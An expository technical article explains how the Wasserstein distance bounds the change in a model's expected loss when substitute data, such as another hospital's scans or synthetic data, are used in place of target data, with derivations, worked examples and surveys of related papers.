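# Wasserstein distance as a bound on performance change when a machine-learning model is trained on substitute data

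## What the bound says

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. In machine learning, it bounds how much a model's average performance can change when data from one source are substituted for data from another. Such substitutions are common. For example, a hospital considering a model for reading scans often has test results from another hospital but few labelled scans of its own.

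A model's results at one site can greatly overstate how well it will perform at another. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on mammograms from Duke University, unchanged, on mammograms from Emory University and from the vendor iCAD. For classifying the margin, or edge, of a lesion, the model had an AUC of 0.95 on 78 Duke test images, 0.63 on Emory's images and 0.70 on iCAD's. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Two other models trained on the same Duke data had similar drops. All three also got worse at predicting malignancy, by 0.12 on average, which the researchers attributed to shifts in the data distribution and the small size of mammography datasets.

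*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 18.8% of the studies it covered. So it would help to know, before testing the model on the new hospital's scans, how much its performance could drop.

### Loss, slope and transport cost

Call the distribution of the data on which performance matters the target distribution, P. In the example that is Emory's stream of scans and diagnoses. The substitute distribution, Q, is the distribution of the data used in their place, here Duke's. Write z for a single example, an input together with its label. A loss ℓ_h(z) is a number for how wrong model h is on z, and the expected loss, or risk, is its average over a distribution:

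R_P(h) = E_P[ℓ_h(z)].

An error rate is an average of this kind, but AUC is not, because it depends on pairs of cases. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classification, reports on a chest X-ray model trained on a cohort of children in Guangzhou. The model classified 97.9% of cases correctly in that cohort and 79.5% on scans from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its error rate rose from 2.1% to 20.5%, so the difference in expected loss was 18.4 percentage points. This difference, R_P(h) − R_Q(h), is called the fixed-model gap because both terms use the same model h. The next section covers models trained on Q instead of P.

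Two quantities limit the gap, and both need a distance d(z, z′) between examples. The Lipschitz constant L of the loss is the largest ratio of change in loss to distance moved:

L = the largest value of |ℓ_h(z) − ℓ_h(z′)| / d(z, z′) over all pairs z ≠ z′.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the loss function's Lipschitz constant, L, as the slope of the steepest line segment joining two points on the function's graph. If L is 3, shifting an example by 0.1 changes its loss by at most 0.3. An error rate has no finite L when inputs vary continuously, because the loss on a single case jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The bound therefore requires a loss that changes gradually.

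The hinge loss is one example of a Lipschitz loss. For a two-class model with score s(x) and labels y = +1 or −1, it equals max(0, 1 − y·s(x)), which is zero when y·s(x) is at least 1 and grows linearly as y·s(x) falls below 1. Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, define the distance between two examples as the distance between their inputs, plus 1 if their labels differ. If the absolute value of the score never exceeds M and the score has Lipschitz constant L0 in the input, then the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2M or L0, whichever is larger. The 2M accounts for differences in labels, which a distance over inputs alone would leave out. The section on labels describes the problem this causes.

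The other quantity is the Wasserstein distance itself. Picture Q as a pile of sand, and P as the shape the pile should take. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each place to each other place. In probability terms the plan is a coupling: a joint distribution γ over pairs (z, z′) in which z, taken alone, follows P and z′, taken alone, follows Q. Moving a unit of mass costs the distance it travels, and W1 is the bill for the cheapest plan:

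W1(P,Q) = the minimum, over all couplings γ of P and Q, of E_γ[d(z, z′)].

Computer scientists also call W1 the earth mover's distance. Kuhn and colleagues trace the underlying theory to Monge in 1781 and its formal version to Kantorovich in 1942. W1 is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution.

### Deriving the bound

Take any coupling γ at all. Since z follows P and z′ follows Q, the gap in expected loss is just the average difference in loss within a pair:

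R_P(h) − R_Q(h) = E_γ[ℓ_h(z) − ℓ_h(z′)].

Within each pair, the two losses differ by at most L times the distance between the two examples. Hence

|R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| ≤ E_γ|ℓ_h(z) − ℓ_h(z′)| ≤ L · E_γ[d(z, z′)].

This holds for every coupling, and γ does not appear on the left. The best choice is then the cheapest coupling, whose average distance is W1 by definition:

|R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| ≤ L · W1(P,Q).

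Kuhn and colleagues prove the same inequality slightly differently, by dividing the loss by L and applying the duality theorem below. They interpret L as an amplification factor, because an error in the data distribution can change the expected loss by at most L times the size of that error.

The derivation works for any transport plan, so a suboptimal plan still gives a valid bound, only a larger one. It also requires L and W1 to use the same distance d. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies W1 by 255 and divides L by 255, so their product, which is in units of loss, doesn't change. Either factor alone therefore means very little unless its distance is stated.

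### What duality adds

So far L · W1 is only a ceiling, and nothing rules out a lower one. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality settles this. It states that

W1(P,Q) = the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The inequality above, with L = 1, shows that no such function can have a gap larger than W1. The more substantial part of the result is that some function has a gap equal to W1.

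Kuhn and colleagues explain the idea with a haulage contract. A haulier offers to buy the sand wherever Q has it and to sell it back wherever P needs it. The owner accepts only if, on every route, the selling price exceeds the buying price by no more than the cost of carrying the sand along that route. General duality theory then gives an equality: the haulier's best possible profit is the owner's cheapest transport bill. What remains is to merge the two price lists into one function, and Thickstun, in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality*, does it with a short construction. In the language of the contract, let κ(z) be the lowest cost of getting sand to z, that is, the minimum over all places u of the buying price at u plus the distance from u to z. Three facts follow:

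- κ changes no faster than distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.
- κ is at least as high as the haulier's selling price everywhere, because the owner would have refused the contract otherwise.
- κ is no higher than the buying price anywhere, because buying on the spot costs no transport.

Trading at the single price κ therefore earns at least as much as trading at the two lists, so a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 attains W1.

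Multiplying that function by L gives a loss with Lipschitz constant L whose gap between the original and substitute data is exactly L · W1. So if only the Lipschitz constant is known, no smaller bound holds for every loss with that constant.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the data are points on a line. P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, and Q puts half on 0 and half on 1.2. One plan for turning P into Q leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the other half by 0.2, for an average distance of 0.1. Pairing points at random gives an average of 0.6, and sending 0 to 1.2 and 1 to 0 gives 1.1. By duality, no plan can average less than 0.1, because the function f(x) = x has Lipschitz constant 1 and its averages under P and Q, 0.5 and 0.6, differ by 0.1. So W1(P,Q) = 0.1.

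Now take two losses, both with L = 3. The bound for each is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

| Loss | At 0 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Expected loss on P | Expected loss on Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 3\|x − 1.1\| | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

The loss 3x meets the bound exactly. The loss 3|x − 1.1| is just as steep, but it falls to zero between 1 and 1.2 and climbs back to its starting value, so moving mass from 1 to 1.2 does not change the expected loss. L measures only the maximum steepness of a loss, not how much the loss changes between the particular points that the mass leaves and reaches.

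The bound can also be loose because changes in the loss cancel out. With the same loss 3x and the same P, a substitute with half its mass at 0.1 and half at 0.9 is again at distance 0.1, so the bound is again 0.3. The loss rises by 0.3 on one half of the mass and falls by 0.3 on the other, so the expected loss is 1.5 under both distributions. The bound is therefore tight for the worst-case loss but may be very loose for the actual loss. A large L · W1 means only that L and W1 alone cannot rule out a drop in performance, and is not evidence that one will occur.

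### Why not a more familiar measure

Total variation and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence are better-known ways to compare distributions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is infinite if P puts mass where Q has none. In the worked example, total variation is 0.5 and the KL divergence of P from Q is infinite. If Q's second point moves from 1.2 to 1.0001, W1 falls from 0.1 to 0.00005, and if the point moves to 50 instead, W1 rises to 24.5. Total variation and KL divergence stay the same in both cases.

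Two image distributions normally have almost no overlap, so total variation and KL divergence cannot show how close they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with uniform distributions on two parallel line segments in the plane, a distance θ apart. W1 equals θ, while total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite for every nonzero θ. The paper argues that real data often lie on thin surfaces in a much larger space, and that two such surfaces are unlikely to overlap much. Scans from two hospitals, for example, will almost never match pixel for pixel, so total variation and KL divergence would be at their maximum whether the scanners were nearly identical or completely different. W1 does fall to zero as the substitute distribution approaches the target. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves that, on compact spaces, W1 tends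 to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly, which means that the average of every continuous function converges.

Total variation also bounds the gap, and it doesn't require a smooth loss, so it covers error rates, for which L is infinite. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that total variation is a transport cost in which every move costs 1, whatever its length. The Lipschitz constant of a loss is then its range, so the same derivation shows that the gap is at most the range times the total variation. For the loss 3x in the example, this gives 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8, six times the Wasserstein bound. Total variation can be the better tool where P and Q share most of their mass.

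KL divergence has a different limitation. Kuhn and colleagues point out that every distribution within a finite KL divergence of a reference distribution puts probability only where the reference does. A guarantee based on KL divergence therefore cannot cover a target hospital whose scans include even one kind of image that the substitute data lack. A Wasserstein guarantee can, but the bound is looser the farther those images are from the substitute data.

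### The worst case within a given distance

The bound also works when P is unknown and one has only a limit r on its distance from Q. This is the setting of distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of a known one. For every P within distance r of Q,

R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + r · L.

The right-hand side of the bound is the current loss plus a penalty. The bound holds for any Lipschitz loss, and under stronger conditions the right-hand side equals the worst-case loss. The book-length survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves this equality when the data can lie anywhere in d-dimensional space and the loss is convex in the data, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. It credits the connection to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, whose *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*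 (2015) covers losses that are the maximum of finitely many linear functions.

The loss 3|x − 1.1| is of that type. Its gap between P and Q was zero only because of where the target P happened to lie. If the target had put its second half on 1.4 instead of 1, it would still have been 0.1 away from Q, but the expected loss would have been 2.1 on the target and 1.8 on Q, a gap of the full 0.3 that the bound allows.

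Often no single distribution reaches the worst case. The proof moves a fraction q of the mass a distance r/q in the steepest direction, then lets q shrink, so a smaller share of the mass moves farther. Some of the resulting distributions are unrealistic for scans, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. If the data space is limited, or the loss is not convex in its input (the usual case for a neural network), the upper bound still holds but may not equal the worst case. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) notes that a Lipschitz condition alone cannot guarantee equality, since any number above a valid Lipschitz constant is also a valid constant. Various papers have added conditions, including convexity, to obtain equality.

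How pessimistic is the worst case, compared with the loss on the actual target? Lee and Raginsky's Proposition 1 answers this. Write R_r(Q,h) for the worst expected loss within distance r of Q. For any target P in that range,

R_P(h) ≤ R_r(Q,h) ≤ R_P(h) + 2L · r.

The bound has a factor of 2 because the target and the worst distribution can lie on opposite sides of Q, each at distance r, which puts them up to 2r apart. For the loss 3x, the gap can be as large as the bound allows. In one such case, the expected loss is 1.8 on Q, 2.1 at worst within distance 0.1 of Q, and 1.5 on the real target, so planning for the worst case would overestimate the loss by 0.6.

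## From testing on substitute data to training on it

The bound L · W1(P,Q) compares one model's losses on two distributions. A hospital that trains its model on another hospital's scans faces a further problem, because the choice of data also changes the model. Let h_Q be the model with the lowest expected loss on Q, within whatever class of models the developers consider, and let h_P be the model in that class with the lowest expected loss on P. The training gap is

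R_P(h_Q) − R_P(h_P).

Both terms use the target distribution and differ only in the model. The gap is the performance the hospital loses by training on substitute data instead of its own. It cannot be negative, because no model in the class does better on P than h_P.

The fixed-model bound still applies to h_Q after training, so the model's expected loss on P is at most R_Q(h_Q) + L · W1(P,Q). However, the bound doesn't limit how much better a model trained on target data would have done. For example, if h_Q has an expected loss of 0.3 on both distributions, its fixed-model gap is zero, but a model trained on P might have reached 0.1, which would make the training gap 0.2.

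### Comparing losses

One way to bound the training gap is to add and subtract the losses of both models on Q:

R_P(h_Q) − R_P(h_P) = [R_P(h_Q) − R_Q(h_Q)] + [R_Q(h_Q) − R_Q(h_P)] + [R_Q(h_P) − R_P(h_P)].

The outer brackets are fixed-model gaps, one for h_Q and one for h_P. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the losses of both models, each of these brackets is at most L · W1(P,Q). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because h_Q has the lowest loss on Q. So

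R_P(h_Q) − R_P(h_P) ≤ 2L · W1(P,Q).

Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, derived this result from the lowest expected loss a class of models can attain on a distribution. The lowest losses on P and Q differ by at most L · W1, without the factor of 2, because h_Q can also be used on P. The lowest loss on P is therefore at most R_P(h_Q), which is at most R_Q(h_Q) + L · W1. Xu then shows that the training gap can be up to twice as large as this bound, since it also depends on how much h_P's loss changes between the distributions. *Performative Power* (2022), which is about firms whose predictions influence people's behaviour, contains a proof with the same structure that also uses the Lipschitz constant twice.

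Without further assumptions, the factor of 2 is necessary. Let P put all its mass on 0 and Q all its mass on 0.1, and suppose there are only two models, a with loss 0.6 − 3x and b with loss 3x, so L is 3 for both. Both models have a loss of 0.3 on Q, so training on Q could return either one. But on P, model a has a loss of 0.6 and model b has a loss of 0. If training returns model a, the training gap is 0.6, which is exactly 2 × 3 × 0.1.

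### Imperfect training, finite samples and mixed data

Training rarely finds the exact minimum. If the returned model ĥ has an expected loss on Q within ε of the lowest possible, the middle bracket is at most ε instead of zero, and the bound becomes 2L · W1 + ε. This bound holds when ĥ is compared with any model in the class whose loss has Lipschitz constant L, so the model the hospital would have trained on its own scans, drawn from P, does not have to be a minimiser.

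Finite data add another term. Training minimises the average loss over n examples from Q, not the expected loss. Write Δ for the largest difference between these two quantities over all models in the class. Sampling can make ĥ look better than it is by up to Δ, and its competitor look worse by up to Δ, so

R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h_P) ≤ 2L · W1(P,Q) + 2Δ + ε,

where ε is now the shortfall on the training sample. Δ usually falls as n grows, and rises with the variety of models in the class.

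Alternatively, one can treat the sample itself as the substitute distribution, with mass 1/n on each example. The bound is then 2L times the distance from P to the sample, plus ε, with no Δ term. It does not depend on how many parameters the model has, but it depends heavily on the dimension of the data. Xu works out the case where the sample comes from P itself. For absolute error and predictions that are Lipschitz in p > 1 input features, the bound on the expected training gap shrinks like n^(−1/(p+1)). With nine features, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many examples.

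Developers often mix substitute data with target data. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) analyses a mixture in which a share α of the data comes from a generator. Its theorem covers only a fixed model, but the comparison of losses extends it to training. For any model, the difference between its losses on the mixture and on P is α times the difference between its losses on generated data and on P. The bound on each outer bracket is therefore multiplied by α, and the training gap is at most 2αL · W1, where W1 is the distance from P to the generated data. If a quarter of the data is synthetic, the bound is a quarter of the bound for purely synthetic data.

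Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026) get a different extra term for *TAKE*, a method for compressing a text corpus to as little as 0.1% of its size. They use the same three brackets, but for the middle one they assume that the losses of the two trained models differ by at most β_K on every possible example, where K is the number of texts kept. Their bound is 2L · W1 + β_K. But the assumption alone limits the gap to β_K, because if the losses differ by at most β_K on every example, so do their averages over any distribution. The Wasserstein term is therefore unnecessary. The assumption is also strong. Vo and colleagues base it on uniform stability, which in its standard form concerns a change to one training example, not the replacement of a whole corpus. A sounder proof would use the fact that training minimises the loss on the compressed corpus, which gives 2L · W1 + ε.

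Their experiments do show how large training gaps can be in practice. The language model BERT classified 93.9% of news articles correctly after training on the full AG News corpus, and 89.8% after training on the 0.1% version. On IMDb film reviews, the same compression lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 71.6%.

### Following the parameters

A second argument bounds how far the learned parameters move, and then how much that movement can cost. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let θ_P and θ_Q be the values that minimise the expected loss on P and on Q. The argument needs two constants:

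- The expected loss on Q is μ-strongly convex in θ. It curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least μ, so its gradients at two parameter settings differ by at least μ times the distance between the settings.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is G-Lipschitz in the data. Moving an example by a distance d changes that example's gradient by at most G · d.

At θ_P the gradient of the expected loss on P is zero. Now replace P by Q. The coupling argument behind the fixed-model bound, with the gradient in place of the loss, shows that the average gradient changes by at most G · W1:

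‖∇R_Q(θ_P)‖ ≤ G · W1(P,Q).

At θ_Q the gradient of the loss on Q is zero. By strong convexity, the gradient at θ_P must then be at least μ‖θ_P − θ_Q‖. Combining the two inequalities gives

‖θ_P − θ_Q‖ ≤ (G/μ) · W1(P,Q).

If the expected loss on P is K-Lipschitz in the parameters, the training gap is at most K(G/μ) · W1(P,Q).

The parameter bound comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) states it as a separate lemma that also covers parameters restricted to a closed convex set. In that case the minimum may lie on the boundary, where the gradient need not be zero.

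Perdomo and colleagues studied predictions that change the data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains on the new data, its predictions change again. Suppose that moving the parameters by δ moves the data distribution by at most s · δ in Wasserstein distance. The next round of training then moves the parameters by at most (G/μ) · s · δ. When sG/μ is below 1, the changes shrink from round to round and the parameters converge.

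*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that only the expected loss needs to be strongly convex, not the loss on each example. For instance, the squared error of a linear model on a single patient is flat in every parameter direction that leaves that patient's prediction unchanged, but the average over sufficiently varied patients can curve in every direction.

Ordinary convexity, however, is too weak to limit how far the best parameter moves. Let z be a number between −1 and 1, let θ lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 + zθ, which is a straight line in θ. If z averages 0.001 under P, the best parameter is 0. If Q shifts every value of z down by 0.002, the average is −0.001 and the best parameter is 1, so a tiny shift in the data moves the parameter across its whole range. The expected loss on P rises only from 1 at θ = 0 to 1.001 at θ = 1. Comparing losses still gives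 a small bound on this increase, 0.004, because L is at most 1.

### A worked example: estimating a mean

Suppose the data are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model is a single number θ in the same range, used as the prediction for every example. The loss on a data point z is ½(z − θ)², and the expected loss is lowest when θ is the mean. P puts half its mass on 0.2 and half on 0.6. Q shifts both points up by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.7, so W1(P,Q) = 0.1.

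Training on P gives θ_P = 0.4 and training on Q gives θ_Q = 0.5. The expected loss on P is 0.02 for θ_P and 0.025 for θ_Q, so the true training gap is 0.005.

In the bounds, L = 1 because the slope of the loss in z is z − θ, which is at most 1 in absolute value. K = 1 for the same reason. The gradient with respect to θ is θ − z, which changes by exactly as much as z does, so G = 1, and as much as θ does, so μ = 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses this loss in a simulation and gives the same strong-convexity constant.

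| Method | Formula | Limit on the training gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing losses | 2L · W1 | 0.2 |
| Following the parameters | K(G/μ) · W1 | 0.1 |
| Following the parameters, with a smooth loss | (B/2)(G/μ)² · W1² | 0.005 |
| Direct calculation | | 0.005 |

Comparing losses gives a limit 40 times the true gap. The three brackets are actually 0.005, −0.005 and 0.005, while the bound allows 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The bound is this loose because the loss is steep only for examples far from the prediction, and because moving the two points raises the loss at one and lowers it at the other.

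The bound in the third row of the table uses the fact that the gradient of R_P is zero at θ_P, so a small step away from θ_P barely increases the loss. If that gradient changes at a rate of at most B as the parameters move, the excess loss is at most (B/2)‖θ_Q − θ_P‖². Here B = 1, and the bound equals the true gap. Halving the shift to 0.05 reduces the true gap to a quarter, 0.00125, but only halves the bound from comparing losses, to 0.1. For a smooth, strongly convex loss, 2L · W1 therefore becomes looser relative to the true gap as the substitute data improve.

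This advantage disappears if the loss has a kink at its minimum. If all of P is at 0.4, all of Q is at 0.5, and the loss is the absolute error |z − θ|, training on Q again gives 0.5 instead of 0.4, but the training gap is now 0.1, half the bound 2L · W1 = 0.2.

### What carries over to deep networks

The training loss of a deep network is not strongly convex. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the predictions. If the two neurons differ at one minimum of the loss, swapping them gives another minimum, whereas a strongly convex function has only one. Even with identical training data, a different random seed leads to different parameters and often to somewhat different performance. For this reason, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, trained each model with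 three seeds and averaged the results. The parameter bound can still be useful when developers freeze most of a network and train only a final linear layer with a strongly convex loss.

The comparison of losses does carry over, because it does not involve the models' parameters. It requires a model that comes close to the lowest loss on Q, and a Lipschitz constant for both models. Neither is easy to check, because no one knows the lowest loss a large network could attain, and the hospital cannot measure the Lipschitz constant of h_P if it has too little data to train h_P.

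If the loss is never negative, there is a way around both problems. R_P(h_P) is then at least zero, so the training gap is at most R_P(ĥ), and the fixed-model bound gives

R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h_P) ≤ R_Q(ĥ) + L · W1(P,Q).

This bound requires only the Lipschitz constant of the trained model and its expected loss on Q, which can be estimated from a test set drawn from Q. The bound is smaller than 2L · W1 whenever R_Q(ĥ) is below L · W1. In the mean-estimation example, it is 0.12.

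*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) shows why the Lipschitz constant is essential here. It considers two-class problems in which real and synthetic inputs differ but the relation between input and label is the same. If the generator never produces inputs in a region where some real inputs lie, and the class of models is rich enough, that class contains a classifier that is almost optimal on synthetic data but almost as bad as possible on the real inputs in that region. This holds however small the Wasserstein distance is, even with unlimited synthetic data. Several classifiers can do equally well on synthetic data, and which one training returns depends on the architecture, the initialization and the optimizer.

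The result is consistent with the Wasserstein bound. If a model's loss is 0 at one point and 1 at another point a distance δ away, its Lipschitz constant L is at least 1/δ. When P sits entirely on one point and Q on the other, W1 is δ, so L · W1 is at least 1 and the bound correctly allows the expected loss to differ by as much as 1.

Odunlami and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on images, using 32,200 synthetic counterparts to real ImageNet photographs, made with four image generators. They deliberately searched for a classifier that did well on the synthetic images and badly on the real ones, and found one with an error rate of up to 0.5% on the synthetic images and 99.25% on the real ones. Across a varied collection of ordinarily trained networks, however, error rates on synthetic and real images were positively correlated. Ordinary training evidently tends to avoid the worst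 case, though the theory does not guarantee this. To restore a guarantee, Odunlami and colleagues require Lipschitz conditions on both the models and the true relation between inputs and labels. The excess error then depends on the probability that a real input lies too far from the synthetic data.

Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, derive L from similar quantities. They study regression problems in which researchers can choose the training inputs, such as predicting the currents produced by voltages applied to the surface of an object. Moving an input can change both the correct output and the prediction, so the size of the error has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the true map's constant plus the model's. For squared error, they use a related distance, Wasserstein-2, which is the square root of the average squared transport distance. They multiply it by a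 factor that depends on how spread out the data are.

This bound also applies to a fixed model. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not distinguish between an arbitrary model and a trained model", and that sharper bounds would need estimates of a trained model's Lipschitz constant and its loss on the training distribution. In practice, they account for the effect of training by computing it with an algorithm that repeatedly fits a model, measures its error over a family of target distributions, and adjusts the training distribution to reduce that error. They developed this algorithm for kernel methods, which are much simpler to fit than neural networks, and left the extension to networks for future work.

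Another approach compares the models' predictions instead of their parameters, so the swapped neurons don't affect the comparison. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) does this for models trained with a complexity penalty on both real and synthetic data. It bounds how much changing one training example can affect the loss, and uses this to bound performance. The theorem requires a large enough sample, a small enough best attainable loss and a small enough Wasserstein-2 distance. The distance appears in a term raised to the power 2/(d* + 2), where d* is a dimension. If d* is 8, making the distance a thousand times smaller reduces that term by at most a factor of four.

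### A distance between learning problems

Substitute data usually differ from target data in several ways at once, and developers may also change the loss or the class of models. Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2025), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, propose a single measure for all such changes, the Risk distance. They define a learning problem by its inputs, its possible labels, the distribution of the data, the loss and the set of available models. To compare two problems, they couple the data, as in optimal transport, and pair the models so that every model has at least one partner. For each pair of models, they average the absolute difference in loss over the coupled examples, then take the largest of these averages. The Risk distance is the lowest value that any choice of coupling and pairing can achieve.

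The lowest attainable losses of two problems differ by at most their Risk distance. If only the data distribution changes and every model's loss has Lipschitz constant L, the Risk distance is at most L · W1(P,Q), so this result includes Xu's as a special case. Because the Risk distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the bounds for successive changes can be added. For example, in a two-class problem with error rate as the loss, leaving out a part of the data that makes up 5% of the target creates a Risk distance of at most 0.05. Giving a random 4% of the remaining examples a label chosen by coin flip adds at most 0.02. Together, the two changes can alter the lowest attainable error rate by at most 7 percentage points.

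However, the Risk distance does not bound the training gap. Suppose a clerical error switches "benign" and "malignant" throughout the substitute data. Each model's loss on the real data then equals the loss on the substitute data of the model that gives the opposite answers, so the Risk distance is zero. Yet a model that learned the switched labels perfectly would be wrong about every patient. Bounding the training gap requires pairing each model with itself, which leads back to comparing losses and the factor of 2.

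The Risk distance can also be far too large, because it depends on the worst pair of models. In one of Mémoli and colleagues' examples, every label is 0, the model can predict any real number, and the loss is squared error. Changing half the labels to a small number e makes the Risk distance infinite, because the change in a model's loss grows without limit as its prediction grows. Training would never return a model with such extreme predictions. The best prediction moves only from 0 to e/2, and the training gap is e²/4. A variant of the distance that takes a weighted average over models, instead of the worst pair, is finite if extreme predictions get little enough weight.

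The Risk distance also does not account for how training searches for a model. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and can stop in a local minimum, so the whole shape of the loss matters, not just its lowest value. Mémoli and colleagues give an example in which removing a few models creates a second local minimum while moving the problem by no more than a small amount t. The loss at the new minimum is only t above the lowest loss, so stopping there would do little harm. They also define a stricter version, the Connected Risk distance, which limits how much the arrangement of valleys and peaks in the loss can change. This version still compares only learning problems, which, as they define them, do not include a training method.

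## Labels, and why matching inputs is not enough

The distance W1(P,Q) in the fixed-model bound compares complete examples, including their labels. Often a hospital has many scans of its own but no diagnoses for them, so it can only compare its scans with the other hospital's. A small distance W1(P_X,Q_X) between the input distributions P_X and Q_X does not guarantee a small gap in performance, even under covariate shift, where the input distributions differ but the relation between input and label stays the same.

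Suppose an input is a single number, with label 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. P puts all its mass on −0.01 and Q on +0.01. The model predicts 0.9 for every input, and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label. The expected loss is 0.9 on P and 0.1 on Q, so the gap is 0.8, although the inputs are only 0.02 apart.

This does not contradict the fixed-model bound, because L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, not of the model's predictions. The predictions never change, so their Lipschitz constant is 0. But the loss has a slope of 40 between the two points, and 40 × 0.02 is exactly 0.8.

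The missing assumption is that label probabilities also change slowly with the input. Let p(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The expected absolute loss at x is p(x)(1 − h(x)) + (1 − p(x))h(x). If p has Lipschitz constant L_p and the model's predictions have Lipschitz constant L_h, this loss changes at a rate of at most L_p + L_h. Under covariate shift, therefore,

|R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| ≤ (L_p + L_h) · W1(P_X,Q_X).

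In the example, p rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.02, so L_p is at least 50 and the bound is at least 1. If p rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, the expected loss would be 0.508 on P and 0.492 on Q, a gap of 0.016, and the bound would be 0.02.

For medical images, whether the assumption holds depends heavily on the choice of distance. A tiny calcification changes few pixels but can change the diagnosis, so L_p may be very large when distance is measured in pixels. Substitute data alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, since in the example Q contains nothing at −0.01. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the two input distributions or some further assumption.

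### Measuring distance between input-label pairs

One remedy is to include the label in the distance, as Lee and Raginsky do, but with an adjustable price c per unit of label change:

d((x,y), (x′,y′)) = |x − x′| + c · |y − y′|.

All the mass in the example has to change its label, so W1(P,Q) = 0.02 + c. Changing the label at a fixed input changes the loss by 0.8, so L = 0.8/c.

| Price c | W1(P,Q) | L | Bound |
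|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 8 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.8 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 10.02 | 0.08 | 0.8016 |

Every row gives a valid bound. The bound approaches the true gap of 0.8 as the weight c on label differences rises, because the model ignores its input. In general, if the loss changes at a rate of at most L_x with the input and L_y with the label, then L is the larger of L_x and L_y/c. The lowest bound comes from setting c = L_y/L_x, since a higher c increases the distance without lowering L. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) gives a bound of the same kind, using the ordinary Euclidean distance between feature-label pairs.

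If examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, the transport plan cannot change any label, so each label must be equally common in P and Q. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) call this version the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the distance between P and Q within each class, averaged over the classes. They apply it to a classifier's average robustness, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels wrongly. Moving an input changes its distance to the nearest such input by at most the amount moved. L is therefore 1 for every classifier, and the gap in average robustness between P and Q is at most the conditional distance.

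The conditional distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues used ARC instead to rank image generators. ARC measures how well a classifier can tell real from synthetic images when an adversary may alter them slightly. They proved the conditional distance is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore shows that a generator is far from the real data, but a small one does not guarantee that it is close. In practice the approach worked well, with added synthetic images raising accuracy under attack by up to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

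### When target labels are missing

A distance between input-label pairs requires labels from the target. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, fill in the missing ones with the model's own predictions. Let P^h be the distribution of target inputs paired with those predictions. Training then looks for a model h that minimises W1(Q,P^h), where moving one example to another costs α times the distance between the inputs plus the loss between the labels. Apart from sampling error, the result is

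R_P(h) ≤ W1(Q,P^h) + R_Q(h\*) + R_P(h\*) + kMφ(λ).

Here h\* is a reference model that does well on both distributions, k is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, M is the largest difference between two outputs of h\*, and α = kλ. The function φ limits the share of matched pairs on which the outputs of h\* differ by more than λ times the distance between the inputs. This replaces the strict requirement that labels change slowly, so labels may jump as long as the plan rarely matches inputs across a jump. If 3% of pairs lie on opposite sides of a jump, φ is 0.03 and the last term is 0.03kM.

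In the two-point example, the only pair lies across the jump. If h\* is the true labelling, both of its losses are zero. For λ below 50, φ is 1 and the bound is 0.02λ + 0.1 + 1. For λ of 50 or more, φ is 0 and the bound is 0.02λ + 0.1. The bound is at least 1.1 in both cases, so it is vacuous, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

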